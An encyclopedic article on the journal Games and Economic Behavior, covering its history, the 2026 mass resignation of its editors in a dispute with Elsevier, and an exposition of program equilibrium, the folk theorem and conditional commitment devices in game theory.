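# Games and Economic Behavior: the journal that published program equilibrium

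## The journal from 1989 to 2026, and the game theory needed to follow it

*Games and Economic Behavior* (GEB) is a journal of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what other people choose. Ehud Kalai, a game theorist at Northwestern University, founded it in 1989 and edited it for 31 years. Its publisher is Elsevier. In 2004 the journal published "Program equilibrium", in which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players who submit programs that can read each other can cooperate in a game they play only once. Later work on conditional commitment and on cooperation between AI agents builds on that paper. In August 2026 all seven of the journal's editors resigned in a dispute with Elsevier, and in November the Game Theory Society, which had adopted GEB as an official journal, ended its association with it.

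### Founding and growth

By the 1980s game theory had already changed much of economics, from the design of auctions to the study of competition between firms. Kalai expected it to spread much further. In *Changing of the Guard at GEB*, Herings, Jackson and colleagues describe the developments he had in mind. A 1982 experiment on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division of money and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, had interested psychologists and sociologists. John Maynard Smith's book on evolution and games, published the same year, was bringing the theory into biology. Political scientists were starting to use it too, and because of work in the theory of computation, game theorists had begun to ask how players with limited powers of reasoning would behave. Kalai wanted one journal for all of this, "neither a Mathematics nor an Economics journal".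 This account is a farewell tribute by officers of the Game Theory Society, including Kalai's successor, so its praise needs some discounting. But the journal was broad, and its page at Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management lists its research areas as game theory, economics, political science, biology, computer science, mathematics and psychology.

The first issue appeared in March 1989 and opened with *Games and economic behavior*, a four-page piece by the editor, Kalai (1989). The next paper was *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, in which Aumann and Sorin (1989) considered two players who repeat a game many times. One outcome of the game is better for both players than any other, and each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton following a fixed rule that depends only on a limited number of recent moves. Aumann and Sorin proved that such a game has equilibria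 in which neither player randomises, and that all of these equilibria give the players close to the best outcome.

That article carries the copyright line of Academic Press, the journal's first publisher. Academic Press belonged to the American company Harcourt, which Reed Elsevier bought in 2001. Reed Elsevier (2001) announced on 13 July that it had sold some of Harcourt's businesses to the Thomson Corporation and would keep the scientific, technical and medical publishing. In a letter to editors the same month, Derk Haank, the chairman of Elsevier Science (2001), wrote that the Academic Press journals would join Elsevier's own list and that editors' contracts would generally stay the same. He also promised to "retain the integrity and editorial independence of all journals". In 2026, GEB's editors and its publisher came into conflict over what such a commitment requires.

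Besides his work on the journal, Kalai founded the Game Theory Society with Robert Aumann and was its president from 2003 to 2006, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Curriculum Vitae* for him. The society had two official journals, GEB and the *International Journal of Game Theory*, and offered its members subscriptions at greatly reduced prices. It also awards a Kalai prize for a paper from the past decade on the border between game theory and computer science. The next award is due at the society's *8th World Congress* in 2028.

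Kalai was the only editor for almost two decades. In December 2007 he announced, in *Expanded Number of Editors at Games and Economic Behavior* (Kalai, 2007), that four more editors would join him the following year: Matthew Jackson, Ehud Lehrer, Thomas Palfrey and the computer scientist David Parkes. He explained that annual submissions had quadrupled since 1989 and that game theory had spread into so many areas that editors needed to specialise. As before, one editor took charge of each submission and passed it to an advisory editor, whose name the author never learned. The advisory editor chose referees and sent back a recommendation, and the editor in charge made the decision. The journal therefore relied mostly on several dozen advisory editors to judge papers, which helps explain why their departure in 2026 did so much damage.

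Hervé Moulin, an economist at the University of Glasgow, succeeded Kalai on 1 January 2021.

### The break with Elsevier in 2026

In late July 2026 Elsevier told Moulin that it would not renew his three-year contract, his second, although he had said he was willing to continue. *Message from Hervé Moulin, GEB Editor* (Moulin, 2026), a letter that the other six editors also signed, gives Elsevier's stated reason as "closer alignment with Elsevier strategic priorities and publishing policies". Moulin asked what this meant, and then the other six asked together. By the editors' account, Elsevier dismissed both requests, restated its legal power to make such decisions and began looking for new editors without consulting the editorial board. By 14 August all seven had resigned: Moulin, Sushil Bikhchandani, Aisleen Bohren, Nicole Immorlica, Roberto Serrano, Emanuel Vespa and Nicolas Vieille. They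 had to give three months' notice, so they worked until 14 November. Moulin could have served until December but chose to leave with the others.

The advisory editors followed within days, and 58 of the 62 had resigned by 19 August, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of economics journal resign after Elsevier doesn’t renew EIC’s contract*. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions and other problems in academic publishing, keeps a list of mass resignations at journals. GEB became the 57th entry and the seventh such case the site had covered in 2026. In April it had reported on another Elsevier journal whose editors resigned after the publisher declined to renew their editor-in-chief's contract.

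In public, the editors complained more about how Elsevier went about replacing Moulin than about his job. Moulin told Retraction Watch that Elsevier had "crossed a fundamental red line in the good faith agreement" between board and publisher by not consulting the board on future appointments. Serrano, who teaches economics at Brown University, called the company's conduct arrogant. He said that he and his colleagues had wanted to know what new directions Elsevier had in mind for the journal, and that "their answer was complete silence". He also said he could not work for a journal whose publisher proposes new editors without input from academics.

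Elsevier gave a different account. In an email to the board on 20 August, it wrote that it respected Moulin's experience and had contacted him about possible successors "with a view to including him in shaping GEB's future", but that he "chose not to respond further and withdrew from those discussions". It described changes of leadership as normal for a journal. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that Moulin had completed his three-year term and that the company appreciated his years of work.

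Both sides agree that Elsevier raised the question of successors, and nobody seems to dispute that the contract allowed it to let Moulin go. They disagree about whether talking to the outgoing editor about candidates, after deciding to replace him, counts as consulting the people who run the journal. The editors' main question was which strategic priorities Moulin's editorship failed to serve, and Elsevier does not answer it in its quoted replies. Without an answer, it is hard to judge whether the company wanted a different kind of journal or only a different editor.

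The Game Theory Society took the editors' side. In a statement of 9 October it announced that it would "withdraw its support for and end its association with" GEB from 15 November, the day after the editors' notice ran out. It gave as its reason the decision on Moulin's contract and the search for new editors "without the involvement of the existing editorial board", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Game theory society yanks support for journal after Elsevier fails to renew EIC contract* (2026). In early December the society's *Journals* page still listed GEB under the heading of its two official journals, with a notice of the break beneath the title and no replacement named.

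By then there was no public sign of new editors, or of a successor journal run by the old ones. Moulin had assured authors that any paper with an editor by 15 August would stay with that editor to the end, even past November. He promised only that the depleted board would handle later papers if it could and return them promptly if it could not.

Two special issues were already planned when the journal's editors left. One is in memory of Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who did much to connect game theory with logic, cryptography and artificial intelligence, and who died on 13 February 2026. Schipper (2026), in *Special Issue in Memory of Joseph Y. Halpern*, invited papers on knowledge and rationality on behalf of four guest editors. The deadline is the first anniversary of Halpern's death, three months after the editors left. The Game Theory Society's posting of the invitation, *GEB Special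 Issue in Memory of Joe Halpern*, was still online at the end of August. The other issue marks fifty years of "Agreeing to Disagree", Aumann's theorem about people who share the same starting beliefs. Submissions are due through GEB's editorial system by 30 December 2026, according to the society's call, *Special issue of Games and Economic Behavior in honor of 50 years*. Neither Elsevier nor the society appears to have announced what will happen to either issue.

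### The prisoner's dilemma

The papers on program equilibrium and commitment all start from a problem that the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the story that gives the game its name, they are prisoners questioned in separate cells, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by informing on the other. The payoffs are shown below with Alice's first, and higher numbers are better.

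| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. Here it amounts to picking an action, but in a longer game the plan has to cover every situation that might come up. A player can also leave the choice to chance, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose Alice cooperates with probability *p* and Bob with probability *q*. Weighting the four cells of the table by how likely each one is, Alice can expect

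3*pq* + 0·*p*(1 − *q*) + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + 1·(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p*(1 + *q*).

This number rises with Bob's probability of cooperating and falls with her own. If she switches from certain defection to certain cooperation, she loses 1 + *q* points, which is between 1 and 2 depending on how likely Bob is to cooperate. She therefore does best with *p* = 0, whatever the value of *q*. The same calculation applies to Bob.

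A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by switching while the others keep theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, which gives each of them 1. Both know they would each get 3 if they both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone.

A game can have a bad equilibrium even when the players' interests don't conflict. Aumann and Sorin begin with a game in which two players each get 2 if both pick the first action, 1 if both pick the second, and nothing if their choices don't match. Both picking the second action is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

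### Threats, repetition and the folk theorem

A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to, however well the player responds. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Bob cooperates with probability *q*, Alice's best reply is to defect, which earns her 1 + 4*q*. Bob makes this as small as possible by never cooperating, so her threat point is 1, which happens to equal her equilibrium payoff. In Aumann and Sorin's matching game, the threat point is lower than the payoff from either matching equilibrium. A hostile player can pick the first action one time in three, which leaves the other with an average of 2/3 from either reply, while the matching equilibria pay 2 and 1.

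With three or more players, the threat point can depend on how well the punishers coordinate. They may be able to hold their victim to a lower payoff with a correlated strategy, a joint lottery over combinations of actions, than by each randomising separately. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (2019), also published in GEB, examines this coordination when players remember only a limited number of past rounds. Punishers with longer memories than the victim can coordinate on events that the victim has forgotten, but the extent of that coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of their memory to the victim's.

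A pair of payoffs is feasible if it is one of the four in the table or a weighted average of them. If Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide which of them defects while the other cooperates, each averages 2.5. If they alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only Alice defects, she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. Payoffs are individually rational if they give every player at least the threat point, here 1. The pair (5, 0) is feasible but not individually rational, because Bob can always get at least 1 by defecting. The pairs that are both feasible and individually rational fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3) and the two points where one player gets 1 and the other gets 4⅓. Alice can therefore average at most 4⅓, because if she got more, Bob would get less than 1 and would do better by defecting in every round.

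Players can reach this whole region if they repeat the game. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *d* that Alice and Bob will play another. Each plans to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect for ever. If both keep to the plan, each can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*). A player who defects in the first round gets 5 in that round and 1 in every round after it, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to the plan is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. At *d* = 0.9, the expected total is 30 for keeping to the plan and 14 for defecting.

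The same argument works for payoffs other than 3 each. The players can settle on any sequence of actions, including the one that gives Alice 4 and Bob 1.5, and punish whoever departs from it by holding that player to the threat point. In general, every feasible and individually rational payoff can be reached in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players care enough about the future. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If the players discount the future at all, the payoffs must be strictly above the threat point, or the punishment won't deter them. No equilibrium can give a player less than the threat point, since that player could do better by changing plan.

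The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not that it is likely, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between. Aumann and Sorin wanted to show why players would cooperate, and their argument depends on bluffing. If the players were stuck in a poor equilibrium, one of them could imitate an automaton that always plays its part in the best outcome. The other would try to work out which automaton it was, in order to play the best response to it, and would end up playing along. Limited memory matters because an automaton that never forgot might punish a single experiment forever, and then nobody would dare to experiment. But the theorem applies only to games with an outcome that is best for both players, and the prisoner's dilemma has none, since Alice would rather have 5 than 3.

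The future also has to be open-ended. If Alice and Bob know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds, neither has any reason to cooperate in the last one, because no later round is left to punish a defection. Cooperating in the ninety-ninth round then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Aumann and Sorin note that permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome however long the fixed number of rounds. They describe two ways around this. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that play comes close to cooperation in a long enough game if there is a tiny chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Abraham Neyman replaced the players with finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. He found equilibria with average payoffs close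 to those of cooperation, even for large machines, such as ones with a million states playing a hundred rounds.

All of these escapes need a second round. In a handbook chapter on repeated games, Sorin (1992) lists threats, cooperative plans and signals among the things that appear in long-term interactions but not in one-shot situations. If the game is played only once, Bob can threaten to punish Alice for defecting, but the game is over by the time he learns what she did. A promise from Alice to cooperate doesn't help either, because defecting still earns her at least 1 point more when she chooses, and Bob can work that out too. Aumann and Sorin wrote that people may learn to cooperate under the right conditions, but "they cannot be expected to do so in a one-time, static situation".

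Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked scientists in several fields to write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched them against each other. Tit-for-tat did best. Each of these programs could respond only to what its opponent had done in earlier rounds. A program that can read its opponent's code before either of them moves can make its action depend on what the other program is written to do, in the first round and even if there is no second. Tennenholtz took up this possibility in 2004, and Kalai and his co-authors later extended it to other kinds of commitments.

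## Tennenholtz's "Program equilibrium", 2004

The idea that a program could safely cooperate with a copy of itself was twenty years old when Tennenholtz published his paper. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) imagined a tournament like Axelrod's in which each program receives its opponent's code as data and each pair plays only once. He took the idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with numerical codes for their programs written on their foreheads, though Binmore thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. Howard's entrant, MIRROR, cooperates if its opponent is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In his game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. In a field of five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect, each MIRROR scores 2 against each of its four copies and 1 against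 each defector, for a total of 13, while each defector scores 9.

A program can't recognise itself by storing a complete copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's solution was to write the program as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that its opponent begins with the quoted text and continues with that text in quotation marks, so the quotation never has to include itself. He implements this in 37 lines of BASIC in his appendix.

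As the article was going to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), McAfee worked in recursion theory, the mathematics of what can be computed. The economist Ariel Rubinstein came closest to Tennenholtz in 1998, when he treated the choice of a machine as a game, showed that two self-recognising machines are an equilibrium of that game, and extended the result to other two-player games. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that both McAfee and Rubinstein discussed programs that can reproduce their own code.

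Tennenholtz cites none of these three works. He added the name "program equilibrium", a definition for any number of players, strategies that involve chance, and a theorem describing every payoff that such programs can sustain.

### A program is also a file

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz traces his idea to John von Neumann's 1945 draft report on the EDVAC, an early computer. A computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that any program, including itself, can read and compare with other files. Programmers take this for granted, but Tennenholtz argued that it changes what rational players can do.

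Tennenholtz's motivation was the Internet, where software had begun to act for people. On eBay, for example, simple programs already placed bids for users. He describes two programmers who each send a shared computer a program that determines whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both are better off if both allow access than if neither does, but each does best when only the other allows it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The obvious programs to send are "allow" and "do not allow", but a programmer can also send one that reads the other program first.

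Philosophers had already discussed promises of the form "I will cooperate if you will", and Tennenholtz refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* for an overview. Such promises easily become circular. If Alice and Bob each promise to do what the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both keep the promises. If Alice promises to copy Bob and he promises to do the opposite of whatever she does, no outcome keeps both promises. Comparing program texts avoids this circularity because both texts are fixed before either program runs.

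### The program game

Start with any base game that has *n* players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. In the program game, player *i* submits a program *p*ᵢ in an agreed language. Each program can refer to all the submitted texts, and its output is a probability for each of its player's actions. The computer draws each player's action separately, and *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) is the payoff that player *i* can expect. The programs form a program equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative program *p*ᵢ′,

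*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ, …, *p*ₙ) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*₁, …, *p*ᵢ′, …, *p*ₙ).

In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes the following program:

*If the two programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

His first theorem is that two copies of this program form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, each player then gets 3. If Alice submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so Bob's program defects. Alice then gets 0 if her program cooperates, 1 if it defects, and something in between if it randomises. No deviation earns her more than 1, and the same holds for Bob.

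Defection still beats cooperation in the base game, whatever the other player does. But in the program game, Alice chooses a program, and her choice affects what Bob's program does. The table shows the payoffs, Alice's first, when each player can choose from only three programs.

| | Bob: always cooperate | Bob: always defect | Bob: identical-copy program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
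| **Alice: always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: identical-copy program** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Against these three, the identical-copy program never does worse than constant defection, and it does better against its own copy. It could do worse against some other programs, such as one that cooperates only with constant defectors.

### More than two players

For a general game, Tennenholtz needs a program that can aim at any chosen outcome and punish anyone who departs from it. It stores a target strategy for each player, along with each player's part in punishing each of the others. With three players that makes nine strategies:

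| | Player 1's part | Player 2's part | Player 3's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | target | punish 1 | punish 1 |
| **Row 2** | punish 2 | target | punish 2 |
| **Row 3** | punish 3 | punish 3 | target |

All the players submit this same text, but each copy's action can depend on which player it is acting for. A copy goes through the other players in order and compares their programs with its own. At the first mismatch, it looks up that player's row, plays its own part in the punishment and stops. If all the programs match, it plays its target.

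Suppose three neighbours can each pay 2 towards a shared garden, and each payment is worth 1 to each of them. If all three pay, each gains 3 − 2 = 1. A neighbour who keeps the money while the other two pay gains 2, so without programs nobody pays. The target is for everyone to pay, and the punishment is that the other two keep their money.

Now player 2 submits a different program. Player 1's copy skips its own program, finds that player 2's text differs, and keeps player 1's money. Player 3's copy finds that player 1's text matches, then that player 2's doesn't, and keeps player 3's money. Player 2 gets 0 by keeping the money and −1 by paying, so deviating leaves player 2 at least 1 worse off.

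The second theorem is a folk theorem for games played once. Program equilibria can produce exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least their threat-point payoff. Payoffs are "feasible" here if the players can produce them by randomising independently.

The proof that all these payoffs are possible uses strategies that produce the desired payoffs as targets. Each row contains the strategies that hold that row's player to the threat point. If everyone submits the program, everyone plays the target. If player *i* alone submits something else, the other copies all carry out the punishment in row *i*, and player *i* gets at most the threat point, which is no more than the target payoff.

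Tennenholtz's proof stops there, but the theorem also rules out all other payoffs. The programs randomise separately, so their payoffs can't fall outside the feasible set. No player can get less than the threat point in equilibrium either. In Tennenholtz's language, a program can only test whether another program's text is identical to some submitted text, so the other programs respond in the same way to every text that matches none of theirs. A player can submit a program that plays the best reply to that response, adding a redundant line if necessary to make its text new. The best reply to any fixed strategies of the others earns at least the threat point.

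If two players deviate at once, the remaining copies punish only the one with the lower number. The theorem still holds, because a Nash equilibrium has to withstand only one deviator at a time, but it doesn't settle whether a group could gain by deviating together. Tennenholtz took up that problem in later work with Dov Monderer.

### What the players have to trust

The argument requires a computer to run the submitted programs, though Tennenholtz notes that the computer need not be the authority that carries out the actions. Something must also hold the players to their programs' outputs. If Alice could wait until both programs had chosen cooperation and then defect by hand, she would get 5, and Bob would have the same temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty about people whose intentions are visible to others, since seeing someone's intention gives little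 assurance if that person can gain by ignoring it. The argument also requires that the text the other programs read is the text that runs.

Every program also has to reach a decision. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a language without loops, in which every branch ends in an action. He assumes that a player who submits faulty code gets a very low payoff and everyone else gets a very high one, so nobody can escape punishment that way.

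A smaller assumption is that computers can represent probabilities exactly. A computer that stores *k* binary digits can represent them only to within 2⁻ᵏ. In Aumann and Sorin's matching game, the harshest punishment is to play the first action with probability one third, which has no finite binary form. The punishment would therefore be very slightly too weak, and Tennenholtz says that his results can be adapted to allow for this.

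### Fortnow's charge for computing time

The ban on loops excludes most real software, including any program that tries to predict its opponent by running it. Two such programs can each wait for ever for the other to finish. Lance Fortnow, then a computer scientist at Northwestern University, found a way to admit all programs by reducing a player's payoff the longer its program runs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) multiplies the payoff by δᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly below 1; Fortnow suggests 1 − 10⁻¹² as an example. At that rate, a billion steps reduce the payoff by a tenth of a percent, from 3 to about 2.997. A program that never halts gives its player a payoff of zero, and since Fortnow allows no negative payoffs, nobody gains by running for ever. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a Stanford conference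 in July 2009.

His equilibrium programs also begin by comparing texts. If the opponent's text is not the expected one, the program runs the opponent's program to find its action, then takes whichever action is worst for the opponent. If the opponent's program tries to run the first program in return, it never finishes, and the opponent earns zero.

This punishment can be harsher than Tennenholtz's. Suppose Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice gets 1 if the coins match while Bob gets 1 if they differ. A player who chooses at random gets one half on average whatever the other does, and this is the threat point. Fortnow's players may pick their programs at random, but the programs can't randomise. The punisher reads the program that the deviator actually picked, works out which side it will show and wins every time.

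Fortnow's folk theorem also covers joint lotteries, using a technique adapted from later work by Kalai and his co-authors. The theorem gets within any chosen distance of the desired payoffs if δ is close enough to 1, but it fails in some games where a player has nothing to gain from reading the other program. In Fortnow's example, one player can immediately get 1 from a particular action, whatever the other does, and can never get more. That player therefore won't take even a few steps to check the other program.

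The method works in some games that have no Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number, the larger number wins 100, and a tie gives each player 50. Whatever number one player names, the other does best by naming a higher one. Fortnow's program names 1 if the other program is as expected. Otherwise, it runs the other program and names that program's output plus 1. When both players use this program, they split the prize, minus a tiny deduction for the time spent checking.

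### How fragile the agreement is

Howard had already pointed out that anyone could add a few spaces to his BASIC program and adjust the stored text to match. The new program would recognise only itself, so it and the original would defect against each other, although they otherwise behaved identically. "This is scarcely unknown in the real world", he added. Tennenholtz's program has the same weakness. If one player writes it in C++ and the other in Python, both defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes.

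LaVictoire and colleagues call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique, and they compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know in advance what everyone else would write.

The general program's text includes the target strategies, so the players must agree on those as well as on the wording. Suppose Alice's version aims for payoffs of 4 to her and 1.5 to Bob, while Bob's aims for 3 each. Each program treats the other as a deviator, and both players get 1. Tennenholtz's model has no earlier stage in which the players could agree on targets, so his theorem shows what an agreement can enforce once they have somehow reached one.

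Matching texts does support a wider range of outcomes than the earlier programs that run their opponents' code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) uses Tennenholtz's theorem as a benchmark and reports that those programs fall short of it even with two players. Programs that tolerate differences in code came after Tennenholtz's paper.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. If Bob submits a program that always defects, nothing Alice submits can change his action, so her best reply is to defect as well. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state the general result that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises becomes a program equilibrium when each player submits a program that always takes that player's equilibrium action. Like repeating the game, letting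 programs read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection.

Finally, in some games, players who randomise separately can't reach all the payoffs they could reach in the repeated game. This isn't a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where separate randomising can produce every weighted average of the four payoff pairs. For example, if Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates half the time, she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. In the repeated game, they could get the same averages if Alice alternated between cooperating and defecting.

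In some other games, players can't do as well by randomising separately as by tossing one coin together. Suppose Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two places. If both go to the first, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If both go to the second, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they miss each other, they get nothing. By tossing one coin together, they could average 1.5 each. If they randomise separately, they sometimes miss each other, so the most they can average with equal payoffs is 0.75 each, when both choose each place half the time. Tennenholtz acknowledged in a footnote that his result doesn't use mixtures of programs, and left them for possible further study.

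## Conditional commitment and bargaining, 2009 to the present

Tennenholtz's players randomise separately, so they can't share a coin toss. In *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), which the journal put online in September 2009, GEB's founder Ehud Kalai and three co-authors showed how players can produce a shared coin toss between themselves. They also replaced programs with commitment devices, which are more general. A commitment device is anything that fixes a player's action in advance as a function of the device the other player has chosen, such as a program, a contract, or a lawyer with a known way of working. They proved that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of devices whose equilibria produce every feasible and individually rational payoff, including those that need a correlated strategy.

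### Promises that contradict each other

Suppose two retailers each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If one sells at $450, the other must sell at $400, which forces the first down to $350, and so on. No pair of prices keeps both promises. In 1971 Nigel Howard tried to avoid such contradictions with an infinite hierarchy. Players choose actions at the bottom level, and rules at each higher level respond to the rules one level below. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy found few applications because of its complexity.

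They let each device respond to the other device rather than to the action the other device chooses. In the retailers' case, an advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule to apply to the competitor's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the competitor's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. The newspaper would have to refuse any advertisement that left the price undetermined against some other permitted advertisement.

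Another of their examples is a divorce with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium for the same reason as both players submitting Tennenholtz's program, but the lawyers only need to know each other's type.

Each spouse can also turn up without a lawyer and choose either action. The other side's lawyer then sees that the spouse has no lawyer, but not which action the spouse will take. Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices voluntary if it gives every player this option for every action in the base game. Without that requirement the theorem would be much less interesting, since one could get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by offering the players only devices that cooperate.

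### A lottery that neither player can bias

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case because one pair of actions gives both players a good payoff. Kalai and colleagues use a game they call fight-or-relinquish to show what happens when no such pair exists.

| | Bob fights | Bob relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Alice relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, and the threat point is 2. In a repeated game they could take turns to fight and average 5 each. In a single game with separate randomising, their payoffs are equal only if both fight with the same probability *p*. Each then expects

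2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. The shortfall comes from the times when both fight or both relinquish.

To get 5 each, Alice and Bob can use devices that carry a label, heads or tails. Each player picks a label by tossing a fair coin in private. If the labels match, Alice's device fights and Bob's relinquishes. If they differ, Bob's fights and Alice's relinquishes. Each device fights if it meets any other kind of device.

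Suppose Alice tries to cheat by always choosing heads. Bob's label is still heads half the time, so she still gets 10 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 5. She does no better by always choosing tails. If she submits a different kind of device, Bob's device fights, and she gets 2 by fighting or 0 by relinquishing. So she can't bias the lottery, and leaving it lowers her average payoff by at least 3. The same is true of Bob. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

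For unequal odds, the proof replaces the labels with numbers between 0 and 1. The devices add the numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If Bob picks his number uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random, whatever Alice picked. To give Alice 8 and Bob 2, her device fights when the result is below 0.8 and his fights otherwise. Each device also names the lottery it is meant for and a fallback action. If the lotteries differ, each player takes their fallback action, chosen to hold the other to the threat point.

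This depends on keeping the labels secret. A device that could read Bob's label before choosing its own would win every time, so Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices from the set. For real contracts they suggest sealed envelopes, or a cryptographic substitute in which each player publishes a large number with either two or three prime factors. If the number is too large to factor, only the player who built it knows how many prime factors it has, and that player can prove the count later.

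A finite set of devices is enough if the players accept rounded odds, such as whole percentages. They generally need infinitely many devices to produce every individually rational payoff exactly.

### Restricting one's own choices

Commitment can also be useful without conditions. In *Commitment games*, also published in GEB, Renou (2009) studied players who can give up some of their own strategies before the game starts, then play the remaining game as usual. Renou worked out exactly which payoffs such games can produce in equilibrium.

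This power is useless in a single prisoner's dilemma, because if Alice gives up defecting, Bob still defects and gets 5. But in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, where players would ordinarily reason back from the last round and defect in every one, Renou found that they can reach efficient outcomes by restricting themselves in advance. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one player better off without hurting another.

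### Players with private information

Kalai and colleagues end with an example in which, unlike in the games so far, Alice and Bob each know something about the game that the other doesn't. A treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and it takes two people to dig it up. Alice lives at the first place and knows whether the treasure is there. Bob lives at the second and knows whether it's there. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two times in three.

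Players can convey the missing message through their choice of commitment device. Each player has a stubborn device and a flexible one. The stubborn device sends its owner home. The flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other player's device is stubborn, and to the third place if that device is also flexible. Each player submits the stubborn device if they know the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, so they always meet at the treasure.

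Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, also published in GEB, gave the general result. In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, and all players start with the same beliefs about what that information might be. Forges let players make conditional commitments after learning their own information but not anyone else's. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible payoffs that meet two conditions. Each player must get at least as much as the others could hold them to, given what that player knows, and no player can gain by pretending to have different information (incentive compatibility).

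Commitment and repetition are no longer interchangeable when players have private information. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares the two for a class of games that includes contributions to public goods. Every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game can also be achieved by a cooperative agreement in the one-shot game, but some agreements achieve payoffs that no equilibrium of the repeated game does.

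Incentive compatibility can rule out every efficient outcome. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes this condition by letting each device disclose its owner's private information depending on the other devices. The disclosures must be verifiable, so a player can stay silent but can't lie.

Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 accepts it or goes to war. Suppose that Country 2 would win with probability 70% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, and that war costs each side 10% of the territory's value. A weak Country 2 would accept 20% of the territory, while a strong one would accept no less than 60%. If Country 1 offers 60%, it keeps 40% for certain. If it offers 20%, it keeps 80% when Country 2 is weak and expects 20% from war, after costs, when Country 2 is strong. The low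 offer is better for Country 1 as long as it thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below two thirds, but that offer leads to war whenever the opponent is strong.

A strong Country 2 could prevent this by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that Country 2 may prefer to keep the inspectors out, even though war wastes a fifth of the territory's value. A conditional device lets Country 2 admit the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to a suitable division of the territory and to not attacking the weak point.

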